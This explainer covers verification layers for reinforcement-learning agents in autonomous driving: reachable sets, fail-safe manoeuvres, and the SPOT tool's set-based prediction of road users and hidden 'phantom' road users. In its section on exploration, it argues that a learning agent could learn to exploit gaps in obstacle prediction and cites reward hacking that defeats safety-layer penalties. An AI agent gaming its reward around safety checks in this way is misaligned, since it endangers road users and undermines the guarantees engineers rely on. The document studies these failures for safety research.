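# Predicting moving obstacles with safety guarantees to verify the actions of reinforcement learning agents

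## Why an action cannot be verified without a guaranteed prediction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The action changes the situation, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the step served the task. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Researchers have trained such agents to race drones, drive cars in simulated traffic, steer ships and move robot arms.

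An untrained policy holds no information about which actions lead to reward, so the agent has to explore, which in the standard algorithms means choosing actions at random some of the time. This is harmless for a program learning chess, but a car that acts at random could hit a pedestrian. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) states that random exploration contradicts any guarantee of safety, which is why researchers train and test such agents mainly in simulation. Penalizing collisions helps a little, but the agent has to collide before the penalty can change its policy, and the penalty guarantees nothing in situations that training never covered.

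Action verification instead checks, before the agent executes an action, that the action cannot lead to a forbidden state under stated assumptions. The check runs in a safety layer, which sits between the learned policy and the world and blocks, replaces or corrects any action that fails. The ego agent is the vehicle or robot whose actions are checked. Any other person, vehicle or object is an obstacle, and a dynamic obstacle is one that moves. Dynamic obstacles cause most of the difficulty because the check depends on assumptions about where they will be a second or two from now.

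### What the check computes

Traffic has too many possible situations for engineers to verify a whole policy once, before it is used. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, put the number of distinct situations at 10⁸² or more, even with only ten other road users, five lanes and twenty possible values for each variable. A learning agent also changes its policy with every update, so engineers would have to repeat the verification each time. Verifying during operation avoids both problems because it considers only the current state and the proposed action.

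*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022), which identifies 47 papers that give hard guarantees during both training and use, provides a common notation for this check. Its safety function φ(s,a) takes a state s and an action a, and equals 1 if the layer has verified the pair as safe and 0 otherwise, including when the layer could not decide.

To evaluate φ, the layer usually computes a reachable set, which contains all states that a system can get to by a given time from its possible starting states and inputs. The exact set can rarely be computed, so the layer uses an over-approximation, a set that contains the true one and may be larger. If the larger set contains no forbidden state, neither does the true set. The layer may therefore reject a safe action (φ = 0), but it never accepts an unsafe one (φ = 1), provided the underlying model is correct. The performance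 lost because the set is larger than necessary is called conservatism. In the extreme case, which Krasowski and colleagues warn about, the car stays at the side of the road forever.

The safety layer can use the result of the check in three ways. Suppose a car's policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², but the layer can verify accelerations only up to 0.5 m/s².

- Action replacement discards the proposal and executes some other verified action, either a random draw from the verified ones or the output of a fail-safe controller. The car might brake.
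- Action projection looks for the verified action closest to the proposal. It minimises the distance between a and ã subject to φ(s,ã) = 1, and the car accelerates at 0.5 m/s².
- Action masking computes the verified actions beforehand and lets the policy choose only among them, so the proposal of 2 m/s² never comes up. With a finite list of actions, the layer sets the probability of each unverified action to zero and rescales the rest.

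Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone that flies in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. The protected agents never broke the safety limits during training, while the unprotected agents did so even after their performance had settled. Replacement earned the most reward on average. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution. Adding a penalty whenever the safety layer intervened raised the reward above the average of the unprotected agents, so safety did not reduce performance on these tasks.

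Neither task included another agent, though. The only thing outside the drone's control was a random push from a bounded set, and the experimenters had built that bound into the check. The clean record confirms that the reasoning works when the push is guaranteed to stay within the assumed bound, but a pedestrian's motion has no bound chosen in advance.

### How single checks add up to lasting safety

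An action can avoid a collision in the next instant and still make a later one unavoidable. If a car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s and is five metres away, it has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. To keep the agent out of such states, φ must account for more than the next step. Krasowski and colleagues define it so that φ(s,a) = 1 only if every state the action can lead to is itself allowed and has at least one verified action.

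Safety throughout the task then follows by induction. The ego agent starts in a state that has a verified action and executes it. Every possible next state also has a verified action, so the agent can keep executing verified actions for as long as the task runs.

Each verified action needs another one after it, but the definition is not circular because the chain can end in a safe terminal state, where the ego agent can remain safe indefinitely under stated assumptions. For a car, this is typically a standstill in a place where stopping is acceptable. The layer verifies the proposed action together with a fail-safe manoeuvre that brings the ego agent from the end of that action to a safe terminal state. At the next step, it tries to verify a new action with a new fail-safe manoeuvre. If this succeeds, the agent continues its task. If verification fails or is not finished in time, the agent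 executes the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous step.

Pek and colleagues built a verification layer for cars. It takes the first part of the planner's intended trajectory, adds a fail-safe manoeuvre and checks the combination. The last verified combination is kept in a separate memory, so the car still has a trajectory to follow if the computation crashes. One full cycle took 16 milliseconds in a motorway scenario and 14 in a city one. The layer can check trajectories from any source, so it suits learned policies that nobody could certify directly.

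This works only if the old backup is still safe one step later, which requires the other road users to have stayed during that step inside the region that the layer assumed for them.

### Where the moving obstacle enters

The state s describes the whole scene, including other people and vehicles, so the reachable set must cover both where the ego agent can be, given its motors, brakes, controller and sensor noise, and where each obstacle can be. An obstacle's occupancy is the region of space that it could cover at a given time or during a given interval. E(t) is the space that the ego agent may cover at time t, and O(t) is the combined occupancy of all obstacles at that time. The check passes if E(t) and O(t) share no point at any time up to the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the layer predicts obstacles.

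A passed check guarantees that the ego agent will not collide with any obstacle if the agent stays inside E(t) and every obstacle stays inside O(t). If an obstacle leaves O(t) even once, this condition is false, and "verified" no longer implies "safe". A crash may not follow, because the obstacle may have moved in a harmless direction, but φ(s,a) = 1 no longer indicates whether there will be one. The induction also fails, because the scene is now in a state outside the set that the layer examined, and the stored backup avoids a region that the obstacle has left. Even a perfect model of the ego agent would not fix these problems.

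The prediction model must be conformant, meaning that its predicted sets contain everything the real system does. It can be much simpler than reality, for example by treating a car as a point with limited acceleration, as long as the simplification makes the predicted sets too large rather than too small. Krasowski and colleagues treat a conformant model as a precondition for any hard guarantee. Engineers can usually obtain one for the ego agent from specifications and recorded test runs. Obstacles are harder to model, as Krasowski notes, because their intentions are unknown and a single model often has to cover, for example, all cars on the basis of a few recorded trajectories.

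Much published work lacks a guaranteed prediction. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff classified driving agents with safety mechanisms by the guarantee each one provides, and concluded that guarantees from safety layers "highly depend on the predictions of other traffic participants". Their table lists no guarantee for an agent whose collision predictor is a neural network, one that predicts lane changes using regret theory, or one whose safe distance assumes constant velocity. In each case, the safety layer works as intended, but its predictions of other traffic participants may be wrong.

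The two broad remedies are set-based prediction, which returns a region containing every behaviour the assumptions allow, without probabilities, and statistical prediction regions, which contain the obstacle's future position with at least a chosen probability. Moving obstacles also complicate the induction. For projection methods based on model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of actions by optimisation at every step, Krasowski and colleagues note that the safe terminal set may change with time when obstacles move, and they know of no straightforward way to preserve the induction.

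### Why no prediction buys absolute safety

The obvious way to make a prediction conformant is to include everything that is physically possible. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time, and use an example to show that cars cannot achieve this. A car is in traffic with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If one of them drives into it, the car in the middle cannot avoid the collision, and it could have ruled out this risk only by never entering traffic.

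The idea also fails in open space. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) considers an obstacle about which the robot knows only a top speed. The region the obstacle could occupy is a disc that grows at that speed. If a person who can move at 2 m/s starts in the middle of a round hall with a radius of ten metres, the disc fills the hall after five seconds. From then on, every position of the robot counts as a possible collision, so a planner that requires an endless collision-free path finds none. *Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) concludes that absolute safety among people is impossible to guarantee and proposes the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing."

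Two such lesser guarantees are common. One is legal safety, which means that the ego agent causes no collision as long as others keep to specified rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* gives this guarantee for city traffic, where other road users may do anything that the traffic rules permit. The rules keep the occupancy to a workable size by excluding behavior such as driving backwards down a lane. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares such rules to contracts that each driver follows and may plan on the others following. If someone breaks the rules, a collision can still happen without formally violating the guarantee, which only settles who was at fault.

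Passive safety guarantees that the ego agent is at rest if a collision happens. The method by Bouraine and colleagues needs only an upper limit on other people's speed and no further assumptions about their behavior, because the robot only has to be able to stop before anything can reach it, and the prediction only has to hold for the time that braking takes. If every moving object met this standard, no collisions would occur. However, passive safety alone still allows a robot to stop directly in the path of a cyclist. It also suits a slow robot in a corridor better than a car in the fast lane, where standing still is itself dangerous.

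Both guarantees still rest on a prediction. They differ in which behaviours it has to contain and for how long.

### A worked example: the car ahead brakes

Two cars drive in the same lane at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a gap of 20 metres. The ego agent is the car behind. Its policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.3 seconds, and the fail-safe manoeuvre for that action is to brake at 4 m/s² until the car stops.

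In the first case, the layer predicts constant velocity, so the car ahead keeps its 20 m/s. The ego agent gains 9 centimetres on it while accelerating and another 4 or 5 before its brakes cancel the extra 0.6 m/s, then falls back. The gap never drops below 19.8 metres and has grown to 70 metres by the time the ego agent stops. The action passes the check by a wide margin, so φ(s,a) = 1.

If the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s² from the moment the action begins, that car stops after 25 metres, which is 45 metres from where the ego agent started. The ego agent covers 6.1 metres while still accelerating and needs another 53 metres to stop, for a total of 59.1 metres. Although its own motion matches the computation throughout, it hits the stationary car after about 2.8 seconds at 10.6 m/s (38 km/h).

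A layer that allows for braking reaches a different result. The rates and the response time in this example are values that Hasuo quotes for a rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical driving rules that originated with Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye. With v for the speed of the car behind and u for the speed of the car ahead, the gap has to exceed

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

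or zero, if d comes out negative. Here ρ is the response time, a the acceleration during it, b the braking rate of the car behind and B the hardest braking of the car ahead. The first two terms are the distance covered before the brakes come on, the third is the braking distance, and the last is the distance that the car ahead still travels. The numbers above give 34.1 metres. At 20 metres the action fails the check, and the ego agent has to drop back.

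The extra 14 metres are the conservatism in this example, since the car ahead usually does not brake like that and the space goes unused. An ego agent that could also brake at 8 m/s² would need only 7.6 metres, but the constant-velocity check would still accept a gap of 7 metres, which leads to the same crash at a lower speed. Even 34.1 metres is not safe against everything. If the car ahead could stop instantly, for example by hitting something, the last term would vanish and the gap would have to be 59.1 metres. Hasuo explicitly sets such cases aside, with a comet as the example. The proof covers only the behaviours that someone has chosen to include in the prediction.

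### Masking with likely behaviour

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) examines how well it works to predict only what drivers will probably do, which is less demanding than making a guaranteed prediction. The agent has to turn at an intersection without signs or lights. It can wait or accelerate at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s².

Before each choice, a prediction module predicts the position of every other car by assuming that it keeps its current velocity. Around each predicted position, the module adds a margin of 2 metres for detection errors and another that grows with the square of the time. Isele and colleagues fitted this growth to recorded errors of the constant-velocity assumption and aimed for six standard deviations, which leaves room for some braking and accelerating. The module also predicts the ego agent's position under each of the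 three accelerations, with smaller margins because its intentions are known, and compares the regions step by step until the turn is complete. It masks any acceleration that leads to an overlap, and if it masks all three, the car waits.

No collisions occurred during training in 20,000 simulated trials per network, and the smallest distance to another car was 4 metres. For an agent rewarded for keeping its distance, the cluster of trials with distances under 10 metres disappeared after roughly 7,000 training iterations. This agent timed out more often, failing to turn within the 20 seconds allowed, but a fixed rule with a wider margin did much worse. The policy was also run on a real car at a T-junction in Mountain View, California, though the collision and distance figures all come from the simulator.

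By the usual rule of thumb, 20,000 trials without a collision put the collision rate below about 1.5 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, for traffic like the simulator's, where cars followed a standard car-following model with some random imperfection. The method's formal guarantee is far weaker than this record. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which a quantity with any distribution strays k or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². Isele and colleagues halve this bound because only errors towards the ego agent are dangerous, although halving it is valid for symmetric errors and not in general. They then add the halved bound over the m surrounding vehicles. The resulting bound on the chance that some vehicle leaves its margin is m/(2κ²), where κ is the margin in standard deviations of the random part of the motion.

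The value of κ depends on the assumption that drivers want to protect themselves, so Isele and colleagues count deliberate movement away from danger as additional margin. In their example, the measured spread of 5 metres splits into 4 metres of deliberate control and 3 of noise. The driver adds 8 metres to the 15-metre margin by keeping clear, and the total of 23 metres is about 7.6 standard deviations of noise. This gives a bound of just under 1% per vehicle. If the same driver instead drifts 8 metres towards danger, perhaps while looking at a phone, 7 metres of margin remain and the bound rises to about 9%.

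Isele and colleagues assume that the other vehicles follow a distribution and are not adversarial, and they allow each driver a single high-level decision per prediction, with limited corrections. They acknowledge that this ignores "many pathological cases that may arise in an adversarial setting". They do not list the cases, but an obvious candidate is a driver who speeds up to close the gap just as the ego agent pulls out. This would be dangerous because the ego agent keeps its chosen acceleration until it reaches its target speed and has no verified way to back out once it has started.

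### Exploration and the gaps in a prediction

An obstacle prediction that is usually right might be good enough for an ordinary planner, but there are reasons to think it serves a learning agent less well. None of the works named so far tests this by measuring how often a learning agent ends up in situations where its prediction is wrong, compared with a fixed planner.

A prediction fitted to recorded traffic may be wrong when the agent acts unusually. People's behaviour on the road depends on what the cars around them do, and recordings show how they behave around ordinary driving. An exploring agent may instead creep forward, stop and creep again for no visible reason. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a closely related point about simulators. Suppose a simulator matches reality almost perfectly for one policy, but a new policy performs, once in a hundred million cases, a weird action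 that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident. The simulator may well not reproduce the drivers' reaction, and its validation for the old policy does not carry over to the new one. A prediction fitted to recorded traffic has the same problem, and training produces a new policy with every update.

Training can also make an agent choose unsafe actions more often when the prediction is wrong. If the predicted region is too small, the safety layer approves actions that it should have blocked. These actions often earn a high reward because they use space that a correct prediction would have ruled out, such as a gap in traffic that is slightly too short. Most of the time nothing happens and the agent collects the reward, so it learns to repeat the choice. This can happen without any intent, as long as the agent is rewarded for speed and the error seldom has consequences. Krasowski and colleagues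 discuss the related problem of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward through a flaw in the reward function, and warn that it could also defeat the penalty for triggering the safety layer. They do not examine flaws in predictions.

The experiment by Isele and colleagues supports part of the argument. With the same mask, the network rewarded for distance stayed well clear of other cars, whereas the one rewarded for sparing others from braking would pull in close behind a passing car. Reward therefore moves an agent within the set of permitted actions, and may take it towards the edge of that set or away from it. Nobody tested whether an agent near the edge finds the errors in the prediction. A heavy penalty for near misses would make this less likely, at least for errors that show up often enough in training for the agent to learn from them.

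The number of checks also matters, because even rare misses become likely over many checks. If a prediction misses once in 10,000 independent checks on average, the probability of at least one miss in 20,000 checks is 86%. Isele and colleagues trained each network for 20,000 trials of up to 100 steps, or up to two million steps in total.

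## Predicting every lawful motion of road users: the SPOT tool

SPOT (Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants) is a tool that aims to predict every lawful motion of road users. For each road user, it computes the region they could occupy through any motion that physics and the traffic rules allow. The resulting guarantee is called legal safety.

Althoff and Magdici introduced the underlying method in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*. Koschi and Althoff turned it into an open-source tool for predicting the motion of vehicles in *SPOT* (2017). They added pedestrians, cyclists, right of way and road users hidden from the sensors in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (2020). The default values below come from the 2020 version unless stated otherwise.

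### Several simple models in place of an exact one

Tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake and turn at the same time, engine power limits its acceleration at high speed, and its driver has to stay on the road. A single model with all these limits would be a hybrid system, whose equations switch whenever the car reaches a limit. At top speed, for example, the forward acceleration suddenly drops to zero. Reachable sets of hybrid systems take too long to compute in a moving car, and Althoff and Magdici point out that the exact occupancy of a road vehicle is provably impossible to compute anyway.

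SPOT therefore uses several abstractions, which are simpler but still conformant models. One limits only the car's acceleration, so the predicted car can leave the road and pass through buildings. Another keeps the car on the road but lets it jump sideways between lanes. These unrealistic motions are safe to include because they only make SPOT overestimate where the car could go.

SPOT then intersects the sets. Let R be the set of positions that the real vehicle can lawfully reach at time t, and let A₁, …, Aₘ be the sets from the abstractions. Because R ⊆ Aᵢ for every i,

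R ⊆ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₘ.

Any position that the vehicle can reach lies in every Aᵢ, and therefore in their intersection. Engineers can leave out a traffic rule, or drop an abstraction whose assumption has failed, and still have a valid, though larger, prediction. The intersection may also contain positions that the vehicle cannot reach, since one abstraction may allow a position through one motion and another through a different motion.

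SPOT computes the sets for whole time intervals because two cars can collide between two points in time at which they don't overlap. Althoff and Magdici recommend starting with intervals of half a second, in which a car at 30 m/s moves 15 metres. If the ego agent's region overlaps with an obstacle's during an interval, this may be only because the interval is too long, so the algorithm splits the interval in half and checks again.

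### Bounded acceleration and bounded speed

The simplest abstraction is a point that can accelerate in any direction, up to a limit a_max. Without any acceleration, a vehicle that starts at x₀ with velocity v would be at x₀ + v·t after time t. Acceleration can shift it from there by at most ½·a_max·t² in any direction. The reachable positions therefore fill a disc with

centre x₀ + v·t and radius ½·a_max·t².

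For cars, a_max is 8 m/s², about the most that tyres can transmit on good, dry asphalt. The default is 3.5 m/s² for cyclists and 1 m/s² for pedestrians. The limit applies to the combined acceleration from changing speed and swerving, because both draw on the same tyre grip. SPOT also allows for sensor errors by starting from intervals of position, speed and heading, and it adds the vehicle's length and width to the result.

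A separate abstraction limits only the speed. SPOT uses it for pedestrians, whose default top speed is 2 m/s. Someone standing still could reach that speed after two seconds, when the acceleration disc has a radius of 2 metres. The region then grows by 2 metres per second, so its radius five seconds after the start is 8 metres, compared with 12.5 metres under the acceleration limit alone. The default covers a brisk walk, but a person running for a bus exceeds it. Vehicles also have a speed limit, but SPOT handles it together with their motion along the lanes.

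### Motion along lanes with a limited engine

SPOT needs a lane map made up of lanelets, which are short stretches of road with a left and a right boundary. It follows the connections between lanelets to find every route a vehicle could take. By default, vehicles may change to any parallel lane with the same driving direction, but not to a lane for oncoming traffic.

Along each route, SPOT calculates how far the vehicle gets if it accelerates as hard as it can. Two limits apply:

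- The vehicle may exceed the official speed limit by at most 20%.
- Above a switching speed v_S, the engine limits the acceleration to a_max·v_S/v.

The engine limit follows from constant power. An engine with power P accelerates a mass m at speed v by P/(m·v), so the faster the car goes, the less it can accelerate. Above v_S = P/(a_max·m), the engine limits acceleration more than the tyres do. The default of 7 m/s corresponds to 56 watts per kilogram, or 84 kilowatts for a car of 1,500 kilograms. Many cars have more power than that, so the engine limit is an assumption about the individual car. The examples in the 2017 paper use 15 m/s, and Althoff and Magdici suggest setting v_S to infinity if the power is hard to estimate.

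A driver who cuts corners gets farther along the road, so the prediction must also account for the car's path. Finding the shortest path through a winding lane takes too long, so SPOT uses a path that follows the inner edge of each bend and jumps straight across the lane wherever the road starts to curve the other way. No real car can jump like this, so no real path is shorter, and SPOT never underestimates how far the car can get. It also assumes that the car can be anywhere across the width of the lanes it can reach.

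SPOT takes the rear edge from the acceleration disc. The shortest path would put this edge too far forward if the car drifted across its lane while braking, because the car would make less progress along that path than the distance it drove. The traffic rules also forbid reversing in a lane, so SPOT stops the rear edge from moving backwards once the car could have come to a standstill.

### Steering, priority and the distance owed to the ego agent

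The remaining abstractions remove space that a vehicle cannot or may not use. Because a car cannot move sideways, the first subtracts a circle on each side that the car's body cannot enter even at full steering lock. This mainly helps when the car is slow and its heading is well known. With the very cautious default values, a wheelbase of 1.8 metres and a steering angle of 57 degrees, the circle for a car 2 metres wide has a radius of only 16 centimetres. Koschi and Althoff advise users to adapt these values to their country's regulations. The abstraction also assumes that nobody makes a U-turn within the lanes, since a full turn could bring the car into the circle.

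If the ego agent is going straight through an intersection and has the right of way, an oncoming driver must not turn left across its path, so SPOT removes that part of the intersection from the oncoming car's region. This requires a map with the priority rules, as well as the current state of the traffic lights. Without that information, the prediction is still valid, but the oncoming car's region covers the ego agent's lane, so the ego agent may find no trajectory that passes the check.

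A similar problem comes up on motorways, where a car in the next lane could physically swerve in front of the ego agent at any moment. A prediction based on physics alone often leaves no room to drive past it. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty from 1968, requires vehicles to keep a sufficient distance, so SPOT computes a zone around the ego agent that others must leave free and subtracts it from their predicted regions. In the 2017 version, the length of the zone comes from the safe-distance formula in the earlier braking example, assuming that both cars brake at a_max and the car behind keeps its speed during its reaction delay.

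The safe-distance zone has to be an under-approximation, a set that lies inside the true one, because it contains positions a road user may not take and is subtracted from the prediction. If it is too large, the subtraction also removes positions that a law-abiding driver may take, and the prediction is no longer conformant. The acceleration disc and the lane region contain what a road user can do, so any error has to make them larger.

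Suppose the ego agent drives at 33 m/s and a car merges ahead of it at 27 m/s. With a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, the zone is 32.4 metres long. With a delay of one second, which is typical of human drivers, it is 55.5 metres long. A driver who merges 40 metres ahead leaves enough room for an ego agent that can react in 0.3 seconds, but a prediction with the longer zone would omit this merge. Koschi and Althoff chose 0.3 seconds in 2017 for this reason. In the 2020 version, users enter the ego agent's reaction delay, which defaults to one second.

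SPOT does not apply the distance rule to cars already in front of the ego agent, because the ego agent is responsible for keeping that distance. If a driver cuts in too closely anyway, SPOT predicts the car's motion in its new lane without applying the rule, and the ego agent has to try to restore the gap.

A vehicle's predicted occupancy is the part of the acceleration disc that lies in both the lane region and the area allowed by priority, minus the turning circles and the safe-distance zone.

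### A car at 30 m/s

The following example shows how much each limit contributes. A car drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a straight motorway without a speed limit. Its position is known exactly, and the calculation treats it as a point.

After two seconds, the centre of the acceleration disc is 60 metres ahead of the starting point and its radius is 16 metres, so it covers positions from 44 to 76 metres ahead along the road. To reach 76 metres, the car would have to accelerate at 8 m/s² throughout and reach 46 m/s, which is more than the engine allows. With the default switching speed, the acceleration at speed v is 56/v. The speed then follows v² = 900 + 112t and reaches 33.5 m/s after two seconds, which puts the front edge at 63.6 metres.

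| Time | Disc radius | Disc along the road | Front edge with engine limit | Remaining length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m | 26 to 34 m | 30.9 m | 4.9 m |
| 2 s | 16 m | 44 to 76 m | 63.6 m | 19.6 m |
| 3 s | 36 m | 54 to 126 m | 97.9 m | 43.9 m |

The engine limit removes well over a third of the length at two seconds. A switching speed of 15 m/s would move the front edge to 67.4 metres, so a wrong guess about the engine shifts that edge by about four metres here. The disc also extends 16 metres to each side, about four lanes, and the lane region reduces this to the width of the carriageway. The rear edge is the same as the disc's, because the car can always brake hard.

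### Why the method suits short horizons

The radius of the disc grows with the square of time, from 4 metres after one second to 36 metres after three, and it would reach 100 metres after five. By then, even with the other limits, a few cars would block the whole road, and hardly any action would pass the check.

Koschi and Althoff therefore recommend planning for two horizons at once. The planner can base its long-term plan, such as overtaking a truck, on what other road users will probably do. SPOT checks only the first part of this plan and its fail-safe manoeuvre. If the long-term prediction is wrong, the ego agent may have to abandon the overtaking, but it still has a verified fail-safe manoeuvre.

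The prediction horizon must also be long enough for the fail-safe manoeuvre to reach a safe terminal state. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) discuss the resulting trade-off with comfort in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*. Their simulated car drives at 9 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² in its fail-safe manoeuvre, so it needs a horizon of 2.25 seconds. Under SPOT's default limit, the acceleration disc of another car has a radius of 20 metres by then. Braking at 2 m/s² would be gentler on the passengers but would take 4.5 seconds, and the radius would be 81 metres. The larger regions make the check more likely to fail, in which case the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre.

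On a motorway, braking from 30 m/s to a standstill takes 3.75 seconds even at 8 m/s². Althoff and Magdici also allow a fail-safe manoeuvre to end at a safe distance behind another vehicle, which the ego agent can often reach much sooner than it can stop.

SPOT computes its predictions quickly. The 2017 version, written in MATLAB, took 12 to 25 milliseconds per vehicle to predict three seconds of motion at an intersection in Munich. SPOT predicts each road user separately, so the predictions can run in parallel on several processor cores.

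### When a road user breaks a rule

Drivers sometimes speed, reverse or drive on the wrong side of the road. In every planning cycle, SPOT therefore compares the measured state of each road user with its assumptions about that road user. If an assumption no longer holds, SPOT relaxes it for that road user only.

| Observed behaviour | What SPOT changes for this road user |
|---|---|
| Driving more than 20% above the speed limit | Raises the cap to the measured speed plus 10% of the speed limit |
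| Accelerating harder than the engine limit allows | Removes the engine limit |
| Reversing faster than 1 m/s | Extends the region backwards |
| Driving in a lane for oncoming traffic | Adds the lanes for oncoming traffic to the region |
| Leaving the road | Keeps only the acceleration disc |

On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, for instance, SPOT normally assumes that nobody drives faster than 60 km/h. If it measures a car at 72 km/h, it raises the assumed maximum speed for that car to 77 km/h. The extra 5 km/h prevents the car from breaking the new assumption in the next cycle.

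The lane region, the turning circles, the priority rules and the safe-distance zone all depend on the vehicle being on the road, so none of them applies once it leaves. In the motorway example, the front edge at two seconds would return from 63.6 metres to 76, and the predicted region would extend across the hard shoulder and the central reservation.

In 2017, Koschi and Althoff treated the acceleration limit as a law of physics that no road user can break. In the 2020 version, if a road user exceeds a_max, the limit rises to the measured acceleration plus 0.5 m/s². This makes sense especially for pedestrians, who can accelerate much faster than 1 m/s². A later section covers how often each assumption failed on real roads.

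Relaxing an assumption enlarges the region and leaves the ego agent less room, which is the right response to a driver who has just broken a rule. However, this can only happen after the violation, when the stored fail-safe manoeuvre may already lead into the new region. Koschi and Althoff suggest that if a collision is inevitable, the vehicle should switch to a mode that reduces its severity.

### Vehicles that block one another

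So far, each prediction treats its road user as if it were alone on the road. When a fast car is stuck behind a slow truck, this makes the car's predicted region too large, because it extends beyond the truck's region even though the car cannot drive through the truck. In *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, Koschi and Althoff compute both regions independently and then trim the car's region so that it ends one truck length before the front edge of the truck's region. This is much faster than modelling how the two drivers react to each other.

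The trimming is valid only while the order of the two vehicles is certain. If they are in the same lane, their positions show the order. At a fork, the trimming remains valid until the region of the vehicle in front passes the point where the lanes separate, since the two may then take different branches. At a merge, the trimming can begin only once the vehicle in front will be ahead whatever it does. Koschi and Althoff restrict the method to roads with one lane per direction, because drivers can overtake on roads with more lanes.

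In one test, the ego agent has to pass a stationary obstacle on a rural road while a truck approaches at 8.3 m/s, followed by a car at 28 m/s. With an acceleration limit of 8 m/s², trimming shortens the car's region by little more than the length of the truck. With a limit of 2.5 m/s², which corresponds to a snow-covered road, trimming removes much more, and the ego agent can verify the manoeuvre only if the car's region has been trimmed. This is because a slow truck cannot gain much speed on a slippery road, so the front edge of its region advances less and more of the car's region can be removed.

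Koschi and Althoff recommend running this step only when there is computing time left. It also depends on the assumption that the car stays out of the oncoming lane. If the driver pulls out to overtake the truck, SPOT drops the assumption, and its prediction for the car then covers the new lane and the space in front of the truck.

### Phantom road users at the edge of the view

Predicting the motion of every visible road user does not help against one that the sensors cannot see. In October 2023, a driverless Waymo car in San Francisco collided with a car that had been hidden by a city bus. In February 2024, another driverless Waymo car hit a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites both cases from Waymo's reports to the US road safety regulator, which do not assign blame.

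SPOT accounts for road users who might be out of sight by adding imaginary ones, called phantoms. The field of view is the area in which the sensors are guaranteed to detect everyone. Someone could come into view wherever the edge of this area crosses a lane, cycle path or pavement, so SPOT places a phantom there and predicts its motion like that of any other road user.

The state of a hidden road user is unknown, so the phantom represents every admissible state. It can be anywhere along the stretch of the edge that crosses the lane. A phantom vehicle faces in the driving direction and can have any speed from zero to the maximum speed for that lane. A phantom pedestrian can walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s.

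One phantom per stretch is enough, even if many cars are hidden, because every hidden car has to cross the edge before it can reach the ego agent. A phantom that is already at the edge and may be going at top speed can reach the agent at least as early as any of them.

SPOT only needs phantoms that could affect the ego agent, so it skips routes from the edge that never meet a route the ego agent might take. Where the ego agent's own lane leads out of view, SPOT places a stationary phantom vehicle, so the ego agent must be able to stop within the distance it can see. Users can add other places where people may appear, such as doors.

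Koschi and Althoff simulated an intersection in Munich with a sensor range of 33 metres, where two cars and a cyclist blocked part of the view. SPOT created three moving phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantoms. The speed limit there is 50 km/h, and SPOT allowed for the moving vehicles going at up to 60 km/h. At that speed, a phantom 33 metres away reaches the ego agent's starting position in two seconds. Priority rules helped here too, because SPOT did not let an oncoming phantom turn left when the ego agent had the right of way.

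Orzechowski and colleagues introduced a similar method two years earlier, also based on Althoff and Magdici's acceleration and lane models. They place one virtual vehicle at each critical edge, with a speed between zero and 110% of the speed limit and a heading within 22.5 degrees of the lane direction. Their method considers only hidden vehicles that may have the right of way, whereas SPOT also covers pedestrians and stationary obstacles.

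They tested it at a T-junction where a container hides the main road until the ego agent is about 2 metres from it. Without virtual vehicles, the ego agent approaches at full speed and sees a car too late to avoid a collision by braking, so the two collide unless the other driver reacts. With virtual vehicles, the ego agent slows down early and stops in time. If no car had been there, it could have continued after slowing to about 2.4 m/s.

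The drawback is that the ego agent slows down at every blind corner, even when no one is there. Some of this caution is avoidable, as another scenario from Orzechowski and colleagues shows. The ego agent has already seen part of a side road when a passing car blocks its view. It then has to assume that a vehicle could come from there at any speed, even though it saw a moment ago that part of the road was empty. They suggested tracking the hidden areas over time as future work.

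### Narrowing the phantoms by tracking

Wang, Burger and Stiller developed such a method in *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas*. It works because a fast car does not stay hidden for long. If a parked van hides 15 metres of a side road and nothing has appeared after three seconds, no car was driving through at 10 m/s.

The method describes a hidden vehicle by its position along the lane and its speed. At first, every combination of a hidden position and a speed between 0 and 13 m/s is possible. The method divides these combinations into small cells, 0.2 metres long and 1 m/s wide, and repeats two steps:

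1. It moves and enlarges each cell to cover everything that a vehicle in it could do in the next time step, with an acceleration between −4 and 3 m/s². It then sorts the results back into a grid to keep the number of cells manageable.
2. It deletes every cell whose position has come into view, because the sensors would have detected a vehicle there.

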